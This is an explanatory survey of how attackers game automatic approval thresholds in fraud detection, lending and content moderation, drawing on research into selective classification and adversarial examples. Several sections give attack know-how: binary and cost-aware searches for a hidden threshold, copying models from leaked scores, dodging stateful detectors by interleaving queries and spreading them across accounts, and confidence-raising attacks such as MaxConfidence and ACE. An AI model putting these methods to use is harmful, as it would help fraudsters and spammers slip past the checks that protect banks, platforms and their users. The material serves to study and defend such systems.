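# Gaming Automatic Approval Thresholds

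## How automatic approval by confidence score works, and who attacks it

Automatic approval by confidence score uses a statistical model and a cut-off to process large numbers of items, such as card payments, loan applications or uploaded images. The model gives each item an approval score, and a higher score means that the item looks safer to approve. Items that score at or above the cut-off, called the approval threshold, go through without human review. Most of the others go to people. Machine-learning researchers treat this as a case of selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, in which a model decides the cases on which it is confident and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. "Reject" here means that the model abstains, not that the applicant is refused.

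People have a reason to alter an item until it scores just above the threshold if they profit from its approval, or to push items below the threshold if they profit from delay.

### Approve, review, block

Many organizations use two cut-offs. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes the usual arrangement in financial institutions, where a payment that looks safe goes through, one that looks fraudulent stops, and an analyst examines whatever lies between. Deng's model scores fraud risk. Turned round so that high means safe, the rule for an item x with approval score s(x), approval threshold a and a lower blocking threshold b is:

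- approve if s(x) ≥ a
- review if b < s(x) < a
- block if s(x) ≤ b

A single cut-off is rarely enough because automatic approval and automatic blocking make different errors. A fraction P(bad | s(x) ≥ a) of approved items are bad, and a fraction P(good | s(x) ≤ b) of blocked items are good. Approving a stolen payment and blocking a legitimate customer cost the organization different amounts, so it sets a separate limit for each error.

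The case for automating approval rests largely on cost. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) restates the classic argument, Chow's 1957 rule. The rule assigns a cost to every wrong decision and a fixed cost to every abstention, and the model decides only when the expected cost of error is lower than the cost of abstaining. If a wrong approval costs $500, a review costs $5, and reviewers make no mistakes, the organization should approve without review any item with less than a 1% chance of being bad.

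Social media platforms also automate review because of the daily volume of posts, the noisiness of human judgments and the strain on moderators' mental health, according to *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022). In one set-up it describes, a model checks posts that users have reported, removes the clearly harmful ones and hands the rest to moderators. In the other, a model automatically approves newly uploaded posts, without human review, if their predicted probability of being harmless exceeds a threshold.

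Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, in *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, describe an older system designed to take into account the later decisions of card-issuing banks and manual reviewers. Manual reviews were still triggered by 6% of Microsoft's transactions before its engineers turned to deep-learning models to reduce that number, according to the company's *How to fight the three biggest fraud threats in e-commerce purchases*.

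### Coverage, selective risk and the choice of threshold

Coverage is the share of all items that the model decides automatically. Selective risk is the error rate among those items. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define both for a classifier f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the model decides and 0 if it abstains:

coverage = E[g(x)]

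selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E is the average over the population of items, y is the true label, and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If a gate can only approve an item or send it to review, g(x) is 1 exactly when s(x) ≥ a. Coverage is then the share of items approved, and selective risk is the share of approved items that are bad.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) traces the curve by keeping the most confident fraction of the predictions, deferring the rest, computing the error rate among those kept, and repeating this for every fraction. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without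 Harming Accuracy*, describe a small image classifier with an error rate of about 5% when it labels every test image and about 0.5% when it labels only the most confident 80%.

The curve depends only on how the score ranks items. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) points out that a thresholded score's performance depends on how well it ranks inputs by likely correctness. An operator can therefore use the score even if 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance of being correct. This also helps an attacker, who only needs to move an item past the threshold in the ranking to get it approved.

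To set the threshold, an operator takes past items whose true labels have come in, sorts them by score, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the approved items still meet the target error rate. The raw error rate is too flattering a guide, because a few thousand items can look clean by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an upper bound instead. If k of m approved items turned out to be errors, the bound is the value r that solves

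Σ (j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(m − j) = δ

If the true error rate were r, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be only δ. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − r)^m = δ, so certifying an error rate of 0.1% at δ = 0.001 takes about 6,900 error-free approvals. Their algorithm tries thresholds by repeatedly halving the sorted list. It moves lower when the bound meets the target and higher when it does not, and it divides δ by the number of tries to account for testing several thresholds.

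They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to set thresholds and about 5,000 others to check them. With a 1% error target, the classifier decided 78.6% of the test images, with a measured error of 0.92%. With a 5% target, it decided 96.0%, with an error of 4.86%. *Learn then Test* (2021) applies the same kind of exact binomial bound to selective classification on the larger ImageNet collection. For moderation, Son and colleagues use a related target, precision, which is the share of the model's automatic decisions that are correct. They suggest using human moderators' precision as the minimum, then automate as many decisions as that minimum allows.

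### An average over data like the past

These bounds hold if past and future items are independent draws from the same population. A selective risk of 0.1% then means that, on average, one approved item in a thousand is bad. It isn't the probability that any particular item is bad, and an item that someone built to pass may be certain to be bad.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest case in *Beyond Perturbations*, where an adversary finds one input that the classifier gets wrong and sends it repeatedly. They simulated this attack with handwritten letters by taking test letters that a trained classifier misread and repeating them many times in the test set. Existing selective classifiers fail on this test however robust they are, because they choose which region of inputs to accept without looking at the incoming items.

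Deng proves a more general limit in which no adversary appears. Consider the items that a gate approves today, whose labels have not yet arrived. In one possible world they are all good, and in another they are all bad, and both worlds are consistent with every score and label on record. The operator would make the same decision in either. So no certificate computed from the records can guarantee a current error rate below 100%, unless somebody adds an assumption about how the population may change. (Deng adds one, and combines it with random audits.)

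For example, a gate might receive 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are bad. It approves 90,000, including 90 bad ones, and sends the other 10,000 to reviewers. An attacker then adds 200 bad items designed so that the gate approves them all.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items received | 100,000 | 100,200 |
| Items approved | 90,000 | 90,200 |
| Bad items approved | 90 | 290 |
| Selective risk | 0.10% | 0.32% |
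| Coverage | 90.00% | 90.02% |
| Items sent to review | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Selective risk more than triples, and nearly all of the increase comes from the shaping. The gate approves only 9% of ordinary bad items, so 200 of them would have added just 18 bad approvals, for a selective risk of 0.12%.

The figures that an operator can read the same day hardly change. Coverage rises by two hundredths of a percentage point, and the review queue stays the same length. The damage appears only in the true labels, which in fraud work come late, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint). To push selective risk above 1%, the attacker would need 819 such items, and coverage would still be only 90.08%.

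### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget. Most people who attack an approval gate want a bad item approved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies this as an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system produce the output they want. An attack that changes the input to raise the model's confidence in a wrong decision is an overconfidence attack. Confidence matters because a high score lets an item skip human review. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, observe that people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, while an uncertain model gives them a chance to step in. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine an enemy of a lending company who wants it to approve as many future defaulters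 as possible, and their attack corrupts the model's confidence estimates without lowering its accuracy.

An underconfidence attack instead lowers the model's confidence to force a review. Suppose an attacker sends the gate in the example 5,000 harmless items, shaped to look doubtful. The queue grows from 10,000 to 15,000 and coverage drops to 85.7%. An operator would notice this at once, unlike the 200 quiet approvals. The nearest class in NIST's taxonomy is availability breakdown, a deliberate disruption of other users' timely access to a service, although NIST's examples are corrupted training data and inputs that waste computing power. Rabanser shows that whoever runs the model can also suppress its confidence for chosen groups and deny them service under the pretence of caution.

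A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can only query or imitate it. NIST places gray-box attacks in between, such as when the attacker knows which features the model uses but not its parameters. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a worst-case test. An adaptive attack targets the particular defense in use and is the hardest test for any safeguard. Keeping the rule secret does not remove the motive to game it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people who cannot see the classifier will still try to improve their outcome.

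In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) say that the part of the threat model researchers most often get wrong is what the attacker may change. They rank the possible rules from strictest to loosest. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an existing input and may alter it only in ways that no human could detect. A looser rule allows any alteration that preserves the content, so a photograph of a given person must still clearly show that person. Under a still looser rule, the attacker creates an input from scratch, which must either look genuine to a human or carry some payload, such as working malware. The loosest rule sets no constraints. Much of the research on defenses assumed something close to the strictest rule, which Gilmer and colleagues argue does not capture real security concerns. They give the counterexample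 of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate the changes.

Studies of working systems have found attackers using simple image edits. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of explicit images online in which spammers used conspicuous tricks, such as laying a large colored rectangle over the picture. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that sends pages it is uncertain about to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images in these pages, with no sign of mathematical optimization. The count excludes any disguised pages that the detector confidently judged legitimate, because those were not sent for review.

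### What the attacker pays

Many of the people who game a threshold are not saboteurs. They are applicants, sellers or petty fraudsters who will change an input if it pays. Economists and computer scientists model them as strategic agents, who act when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the rule for an attacker who starts from an item x and considers submitting a changed version x′:

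attack if gain(x′) − cost(x, x′) ≥ m

where m is the smallest profit that the attacker thinks worth the trouble. Say that a convincing account history costs 300 dollars to buy. A 200-dollar fraud is then not worth attempting, and a 2,000-dollar fraud leaves a profit of 1,700. The rule therefore predicts that shaped items will be worth more than ordinary bad ones, and an error rate that counts every bad approval equally will understate the loss.

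The rule also suggests that items shaped to pass will score just above the threshold. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models approval as worth one unit, however it is obtained. A score far above the threshold earns no more than one barely over it and usually takes more effort to reach, so an agent who knows the rule picks the version that passes with the least effort.

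*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes most of this literature for assuming that both sides know the algorithm, which features people can manipulate, and at what cost. Real agents rarely know that much. Not knowing the costs is less of a problem for the defender. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

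### Pixels and form fields

Considering cost also separates two kinds of manipulation that are often both called "adversarial". The best-known attacks on image classifiers change many pixels by tiny amounts, so the model's output changes but the picture looks the same to a person. Every dimension of an image is the brightness or color of a pixel, and the mathematical distance between two images roughly approximates how much difference a person would notice.

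The fields of a form have no such common scale. Kireev and colleagues consider a fraud detector that uses two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. They conclude that it is unclear whether a change from 200 to 201 dollars, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and that this may not matter. A fraudster who gets 2,000 dollars past the detector instead of 200 has made a very visible change but also gains more money.

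Loan applicants can easily overstate their income by any amount, but the chance that the lender will ask for a payslip holds them back. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model this deterrent by giving each feature that can be faked a probability of detection and a penalty. They find that two populations with identical costs can behave differently, gaming the classifier in one domain and making real improvements in another, which a model based on costs alone cannot explain.

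A borrower can raise the score through real improvement, which has no equivalent in the pixel attacks. Paying off a debt and hiding it both raise the score, but only paying it off makes the borrower safer. The classifier receives only reported values, so a borrower who hid a debt can reach the approval threshold with the same form as one who paid it off.

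## How attackers find the threshold

To score just above an approval threshold, an attacker has to know roughly where it is. Some organizations publish it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* gives the example of centralized college admissions, where universities often release the cutoff scores of past years. Lenders tend to keep their rules secret, but Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, describe applicants piecing them together from online advice and the results of people they know. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

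Insiders can know much more than outsiders about a model, though perhaps fewer of them do than researchers assume. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a hospital model used to look for improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full knowledge of the model. Eykholt and colleagues argue that only technical staff would plausibly have that knowledge, and that such staff could bypass the model entirely.

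Systems also leak their scores. Proofpoint, an email security company, used to include its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at another firm sent it a large number of emails, collected the scores, and trained a substitute model, an imitation that an attacker can study in private. They then designed emails that fooled the substitute and used them to evade the real filter. The antivirus company Kaspersky tested its own malware detector and found that pass or fail answers alone were enough to train a working substitute.

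*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) measured how much displayed scores help an attacker copy a model. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each displayed probability supplies one equation, so about d + 1 queries recover the model exactly. When the scores were hidden and only the predicted class was returned, recovering linear models by searching for points on their boundaries took about 2,050 queries on average. A more efficient method trained a rough copy, queried the real model on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and repeated. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Hiding the scores therefore meant that copying took 20 to 50 times as many queries, but it was still feasible for anyone who could submit a thousand items unnoticed.

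### What ten answers reveal

An attacker who only wants to get one kind of item approved may not need a copy of the model. Suppose that the approval score falls steadily as one quantity rises, such as the amount of a payment, while everything else stays the same. The largest amount that passes lies somewhere between an amount known to pass and one known to fail. Submitting the midpoint shows which half contains it. After n answers, an interval of width w has shrunk to

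w / 2ⁿ

and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. This works because the threshold is fixed, so every answer remains true when the next one arrives. Loan officers who re-enter an applicant's details until the score passes are conducting a cruder version of the same search. Randomizing the threshold blurs each answer, although attackers can recover some of the lost information by pooling their observations.

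If the gate approves some items in a second and sends the others to people who take a day, attackers can tell from the wait whether an item passed, even if the gate doesn't report the result.

When a decision depends on many features, the boundary between passing and failing is a surface, and the attacker has to measure the distance to it in many directions. Researchers call this a decision-based attack because it uses only the model's decisions. The first one, designed for images, needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later versions cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

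### When a failed attempt costs more

Counting queries makes sense if they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that in security systems they do not. A platform will simply post a harmless photograph, but an upload that it flags as forbidden may get the account suspended. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

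where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the model classifies as bad, c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger additional cost of a flag. By this measure existing attacks were wasteful. In tests on the ImageNet photographs, between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged.

Halving an interval is part of the problem, since about half of the midpoints fall on the failing side. The alternative comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With only one egg, the solver has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor. An attacker can likewise start from an input that passes and move toward the forbidden one in small steps until the first flag. With two eggs, the solver can take large steps first and then small ones. For an interval divided into 1,000 steps, the costs are roughly:

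| Search | Queries | Flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | 10 | 5 on average |
| Small steps from the passing side | up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Large steps, then small steps | up to 63 | 2 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built these searches into several existing attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction, from 4,975 to 686, was for an early and inefficient attack. Compared with the best previous attack of the same type, their stealthiest version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8.

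The number of extra queries the stealthy attacks needed depended on how they measured the size of a change. For attacks that limit the largest change to any one pixel, the stealthy versions made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. For attacks that limit the total change across the image, they made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries overall, and the researchers concluded that these are probably impractical. One compromise was a pixel-limited attack that took large steps, then small ones, and stopped early when it had made enough progress. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and unflagged queries by 8%.

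They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a typical change that was noticeable but left the content recognizable, the stealthy attack needed 311 queries per picture, of which 79 were flagged. The original attack needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. The detector imposed no penalties, but if an account lasted for seven flags, the stealthy attack would use up about 12 accounts per picture and the original about 25. These estimates may be high, since Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists only a one-day posting restriction at the seventh strike for most violations, and 30 days at the tenth. Someone planning a valuable fraud could easily afford a dozen accounts for one picture, though a spammer would find the expense significant.

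### Searching at any ratio of costs

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows that unflagged queries, which stealthy attacks do not count, can require more accounts than flagged ones. It uses the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, and assumes that X suspends an account after 10 violations. An ordinary attack, with half of its queries flagged, would lose its account after about 20 posts. A stealthy attack might make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit.

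Their remedy is a search that adjusts to the costs. If a flagged query costs c times as much as a passed one, the next attempt goes 1/(c + 1) of the way into the remaining interval, measured from the passing side. At c = 1 this is ordinary halving. At c = 9 the attacker tries a point a tenth of the way in, and as c grows without limit the search becomes the floor-by-floor climb. To locate the boundary within a fraction τ of the original interval, the expected cost is at most of the order of

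c · log(1/τ) / log(c + 1)

compared with c · log(1/τ) for halving. At a cost ratio of 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much in their comparison.

Salmani and colleagues also changed how the attack estimates which direction to move. The usual method samples points around the boundary, where about half fail. Theirs samples around a point slightly inside the passing region and gives the rarer failures more weight. This change alone made the final changes to the image about 40% smaller for the same total cost at cost ratios of 100 and 1,000, but the gains were slight at ratios of 2 and 5.

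If the formula is a good guide, raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 makes the search nearly seven times as expensive, even for an attacker who adapts perfectly. But all of this applies only to attackers who query the real system. Someone who attacks a ready-made substitute makes no flagged queries while preparing, though Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often. Training a substitute on the target's own answers does require some flagged queries, because the training set needs flagged examples.

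### Hiding scores and delaying answers

Hiding scores takes little effort and slows copying, but it can also increase the organization's own errors. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. They consider a firm that designs its rule to allow for the changes applicants will make. Applicants who know the rule move just past the boundary, as the firm expects, but those who guess slightly wrong stop just short of it. Because so many aim for the same boundary, a small misjudgment can affect a large group. A public rule would have approved everyone in that group, including those who really qualify. This difference in error rates can be negative, so secrecy sometimes reduces errors. In experiments on loan requests, however, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections,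 who had fewer results to learn from.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* reaches a similar conclusion for rules that change over time. When applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long applicants remember old rules. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 10. If a gate sends failed items to human reviewers, they can still approve a qualified applicant who falls short, so part of the harm becomes a longer wait and an unnecessary review.

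The best field evidence on delayed enforcement comes from Instagram. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied services that sold popularity by operating their customers' accounts automatically. The researchers set a hidden daily limit on activity and acted only on what exceeded it. Instagram blocked the excess follows immediately for one group of accounts and removed them a day later for another. A third group served as a control. The services reacted to the blocking immediately, dropping below the limit and then probing it. Over six weeks they did not react to the delayed removals, even though these undid just as many follows. The services again did not react when the researchers extended the delayed removals to 90% of their accounts for a week.

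Delay suits actions that can be undone. A platform can remove a follow the next day with little harm, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment. To hide which payments a person reviewed, the bank would also have to delay the safe ones, losing much of the speed that justified automatic approval. Silent removal also hurts honest users, who cannot appeal a removal they haven't noticed.

### Linking accounts and limiting retries

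Probing leaves a trail of similar submissions. Eykholt and colleagues tested a detector called Blacklight, which compares each query with recent ones, against an attack that had succeeded in all 100 trials without it. On a classifier hardened against manipulation, Blacklight caught the attacker in 87 of 100 trials. An attacker who put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones to push earlier ones out of the detector's memory nearly always got through, but needed many more queries. Spreading the attempts over several accounts also defeats a detector that examines each account separately, so the defender has to compare submissions across accounts.

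The effect on honest users depends on how similar their submissions are. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 117,577 photographs of landmarks or in two smaller collections. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that when near-identical stills from fixed cameras were included, Blacklight's average false positive rate was 31% on one image collection and 42% on another. The paper's own method also checks whether the model's scores for similar queries are correlated over time, as they should be if each query builds on the last answer. It reduced the false positive rates to zero and 6%, and identified attacks within about 20 queries on one collection and 45 on the other.

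Attackers may be harder to detect when the queries are loan applications rather than photographs. An honest applicant who corrects a typing error and resubmits the form sends two almost identical queries. The second test also needs at least 15 similar queries to detect an attack, while an attacker who varies one quantity can find the threshold in ten.

A strict limit on retries would stop that search. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters who fed synthetic faces into a Chinese facial recognition system, which apparently allowed unlimited attempts, and used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices. But a limit also punishes people the model has misjudged. Meta loosened its strike system in 2023 after years of criticism that it was opaque and penalized harmless posts, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Making It Harder to Wind Up in Facebook Jail*. In 2026 the company's Oversight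 Board took up permanent bans for the first time, and eMarketer's *Meta’s Oversight Board probes fairness in account shutdowns* reports that it asked how Meta could ensure due process.

People need to know about a decision to appeal it, and the trend is toward telling them more. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram between early 2024 and 2025, partly because of regulation. But attackers probing for the threshold also learn from each notice. Organizations can limit what attackers learn by giving the reason for a decision without the score or the distance to the threshold. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a similar kind of partial disclosure, in which everyone receives the same information, so knowledge of the rule depends less on personal connections.

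## Attacks that make a classifier confident in its mistakes

An attacker who has found the threshold still has to raise an item's score to that level. Much of the early research on fooling classifiers measured only whether an attacker could get the wrong label, which is easier. An ordinary adversarial example is an input changed just enough for the model to mislabel it. With two classes, this happens as soon as the wrong class passes 50%, but if the approval threshold is 95%, an item that scores 51% still goes to a reviewer. Galil and El-Yaniv pointed out in 2021 that the model may be very uncertain about such an example because it lies so close to the boundary where the label changes.

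*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) shows that an attack can often change a classifier's label without making it highly confident in the mistake. The attack changed a single pixel in images that a neural network checked for dividing cells. Out of 3,749 images that showed dividing cells, the network called 3,407 (91%) normal after the attack, but it was more than 95% confident in that mistake for only 895 (24% of the 3,749). The attack also made the network label 173 out of 205 normal images as showing dividing cells, but never with more than 95% confidence.

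A high threshold stops most attacks only if attackers stop when the label flips, so testing a gate with ordinary adversarial examples can make it look safer than it is. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) recount an early example in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. In 2017, researchers proposed running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejecting any image on which the predictions varied too much. This caught 96% of adversarial images in the CIFAR-10 collection and wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary ones. Another team then designed an attack that changed the label and also reduced the variation. It got past the defense 98% of the time, although it had to change the images much more.

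Experiments by Ledda and colleagues help explain why the larger change was necessary. As an attack pushes an image toward a wrong class, the network's uncertainty rises while the image crosses the boundary, then falls as the image moves deeper into the wrong class. An attack that stops at the first wrong label therefore leaves the uncertainty near its peak.

### The most confident wrong answer

In 2018, Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed an attack for models that use confidence thresholds, called MaxConfidence. It looks for the change that makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer:

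maximize p(k | x′) over all allowed versions x′ and all wrong classes k

Here p(k | x′) is the probability the model assigns to class k given the changed input x′. With an approval gate, the attacker looks for the version of a bad item that gets the highest approval score.

According to *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), an attacker does not need to know the threshold if it is at least one half. Probabilities add up to one, so any class with more than half is the model's prediction. If some allowed change gets a wrong class past the threshold, the change that maximizes that class's probability does too. This reasoning fails for thresholds below one half. For example, one change might raise a wrong class to 40% while the right class stays at 45%, and another might raise the wrong class to only 35% while the right class drops to 30%. With a threshold of 33% and several classes, only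 the second change may produce a mistake that passes.

Approval thresholds are usually well above one half, but an attacker who can change an input freely within some limit can raise the classifier's confidence as far as possible without searching for the threshold. Knowing the threshold still helps an attacker who wants to make as few changes as possible. It also helps an attacker with many items and limited computing power, who can stop changing each item once it passes.

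Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot reported results as a success-fail curve. For each threshold, the curve plots two rates:

- success: the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly, with enough confidence to pass
- failure: the share of attacked inputs that it classifies wrongly, with enough confidence to pass

For an approval gate, these are roughly the shares of good items and of attacked bad items that it approves. Suppose a threshold of 95% gives 90% success and 30% failure, and a threshold of 99% gives 70% and 20%. Raising the threshold would send another fifth of the good items to reviewers to stop another tenth of the attacked ones. The success-fail curve shows this trade-off directly because it measures good and attacked items separately, whereas the selective risk in a risk-coverage curve depends on how many bad items arrive, which the attacker controls.

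A measured failure rate is only a lower bound on the model's true failure rate, because somebody may invent a better attack. To tighten the bound, Goodfellow recommended "attack bundling", which means running many attacks on each input and keeping the most confident wrong answer. Reporting only the most successful single attack can be very misleading. If 100 attacks each fool the model on a different one of 100 inputs, the model fails only 1% of the time under each attack, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on every input. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, combining a quick 40-step attack, a slower 1,000-step attack and random noise did slightly better than the slower attack alone. Restarting the attacks from several random points helped further.

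*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) also used a confidence-maximizing attack to test its own defense. It set the threshold so that at most 1% of correctly classified clean images fell below it, then searched for the attacked images with the highest confidence.

### Reversing the order of confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), leaves every label as it was. It makes the model more confident in its wrong predictions and less confident in its right ones. For each image, it works as follows:

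1. Work out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the model's confidence in the label it has chosen.
2. If the label is wrong, shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises confidence. If the label is right, shift every pixel the opposite way.
3. Check the label of the changed image. If it is the same, keep the image. If it is different, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times, and keep the original image if none of these attempts works.

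In symbols, with κ(x) for the model's confidence in its chosen label:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the label is wrong

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the label is right

A white-box attacker calculates the gradient ∇κ from the model itself, while a black-box attacker calculates it from substitute models and queries the real one only for labels. Hiding the model's scores therefore does not prevent the attack.

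Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve (the average selective risk over all levels of coverage), multiplied by 1,000. In the black-box test at ε = 0.005, the area for the network ResNet50 rose from 69.9 to 436.9, while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%. Pixel brightness ran from 0 to 1, so this ε changed each pixel by little more than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

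A useful comparison is a confidence score that ranks images at random. Its average selective risk equals the model's overall error rate, which for ResNet50 is 24%, or 240 on this scale. ResNet50's confidence was therefore worse than useless after the attack, because its more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong. The results for the other networks were less extreme:

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random ranking |
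| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 70 | 437 | 457 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69 | 185 | 301 | 223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 90 | 237 | 318 | 282 |
| DenseNet161 | 67 | 210 | 360 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 81 | 208 | 298 | 265 |

At the smaller ε, the other four networks still ranked images better than chance, probably because the substitute consisted of ten ResNet50 models and so matched only the first network's design. A further test against a group of five ResNet50 models supports this explanation. A substitute of the same design raised the area to 279 at ε = 0.005, while a substitute made of other designs raised it to 182. The main result for ResNet50 is therefore best read as the damage from an attacker who knows or guesses the type of model.

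Galil and El-Yaniv also ran ACE, a white-box attack, on SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain on a chosen share of its inputs. A version built on VGG16 decided 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and the attack raised its selective risk, the error rate on the images it decided, from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network misclassified 646 of every 10,000 images. Before the attack, about 52 of those mistakes were among the images it decided. After the attack, about 645 were, which put selective risk just below its maximum of 8.30%.

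The white-box attack on EfficientNetB0 came similarly close to the limit. The caption of the paper's risk-coverage graph puts the error rate among the most confident 20% of predictions at almost 100%, but its introduction says that about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The area under the curve settles the matter. If the model's overall error rate is e, the area is largest when every mistake ranks above every correct prediction, and it then equals

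e + e · ln(1/e)

At EfficientNetB0's error rate of 22.33%, the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, can be at most 558. The measured value was 553, so nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions must have been wrong.

### What ACE could do to an approval gate

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that keeping accuracy constant hides the attack from a company that monitors accuracy. Constant accuracy helps the attacker less against an approval gate, whose operator cares about errors in the approved pool. If the attacker applies ACE to every item, it also lowers the scores of good items, so fewer of them pass a fixed threshold and coverage may fall noticeably. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would raise the scores of a few bad items and leave the rest alone.

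An attacker using ACE also needs to know which of the model's predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest using another accurate model as a guide. The attacker could also raise the model's confidence in every approval, whether or not it is correct. People who submit their own fraudulent applications don't have this problem, because they know the applications should be rejected.

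ACE never changes the label, so it can only help an attacker with bad items that the model already leans toward approving. With a 95% threshold, it might raise a fraudulent application's score from 70% to 96%, but it would not turn a score of 30% into an approval. That requires an attack like MaxConfidence, which changes the label and then keeps raising the model's confidence in the new one.

### Raising confidence and lowering it

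Ledda and colleagues put overconfidence and underconfidence attacks into a single formula. If U is the model's uncertainty and δ is the change to the input, the attacker solves

minimize γ · U(x + δ), with the size of δ below ε

where γ is 1 for an overconfidence attack and −1 for an underconfidence attack. They tested only the overconfidence attack. Unlike ACE, it raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, so it needs no true labels. Their most effective version pushes each image toward whichever class the model already favors, and it did not reduce accuracy.

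They also tested the attack on unfamiliar images, giving networks trained on ten classes of photographs 600 images from those classes and 900 from a collection with different classes. Normally the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images and rejected them first. After a strong enough attack on those images, the networks began to reject the familiar ones first. An operator who relies on high uncertainty to send new kinds of fraud to reviewers could face the same reversal.

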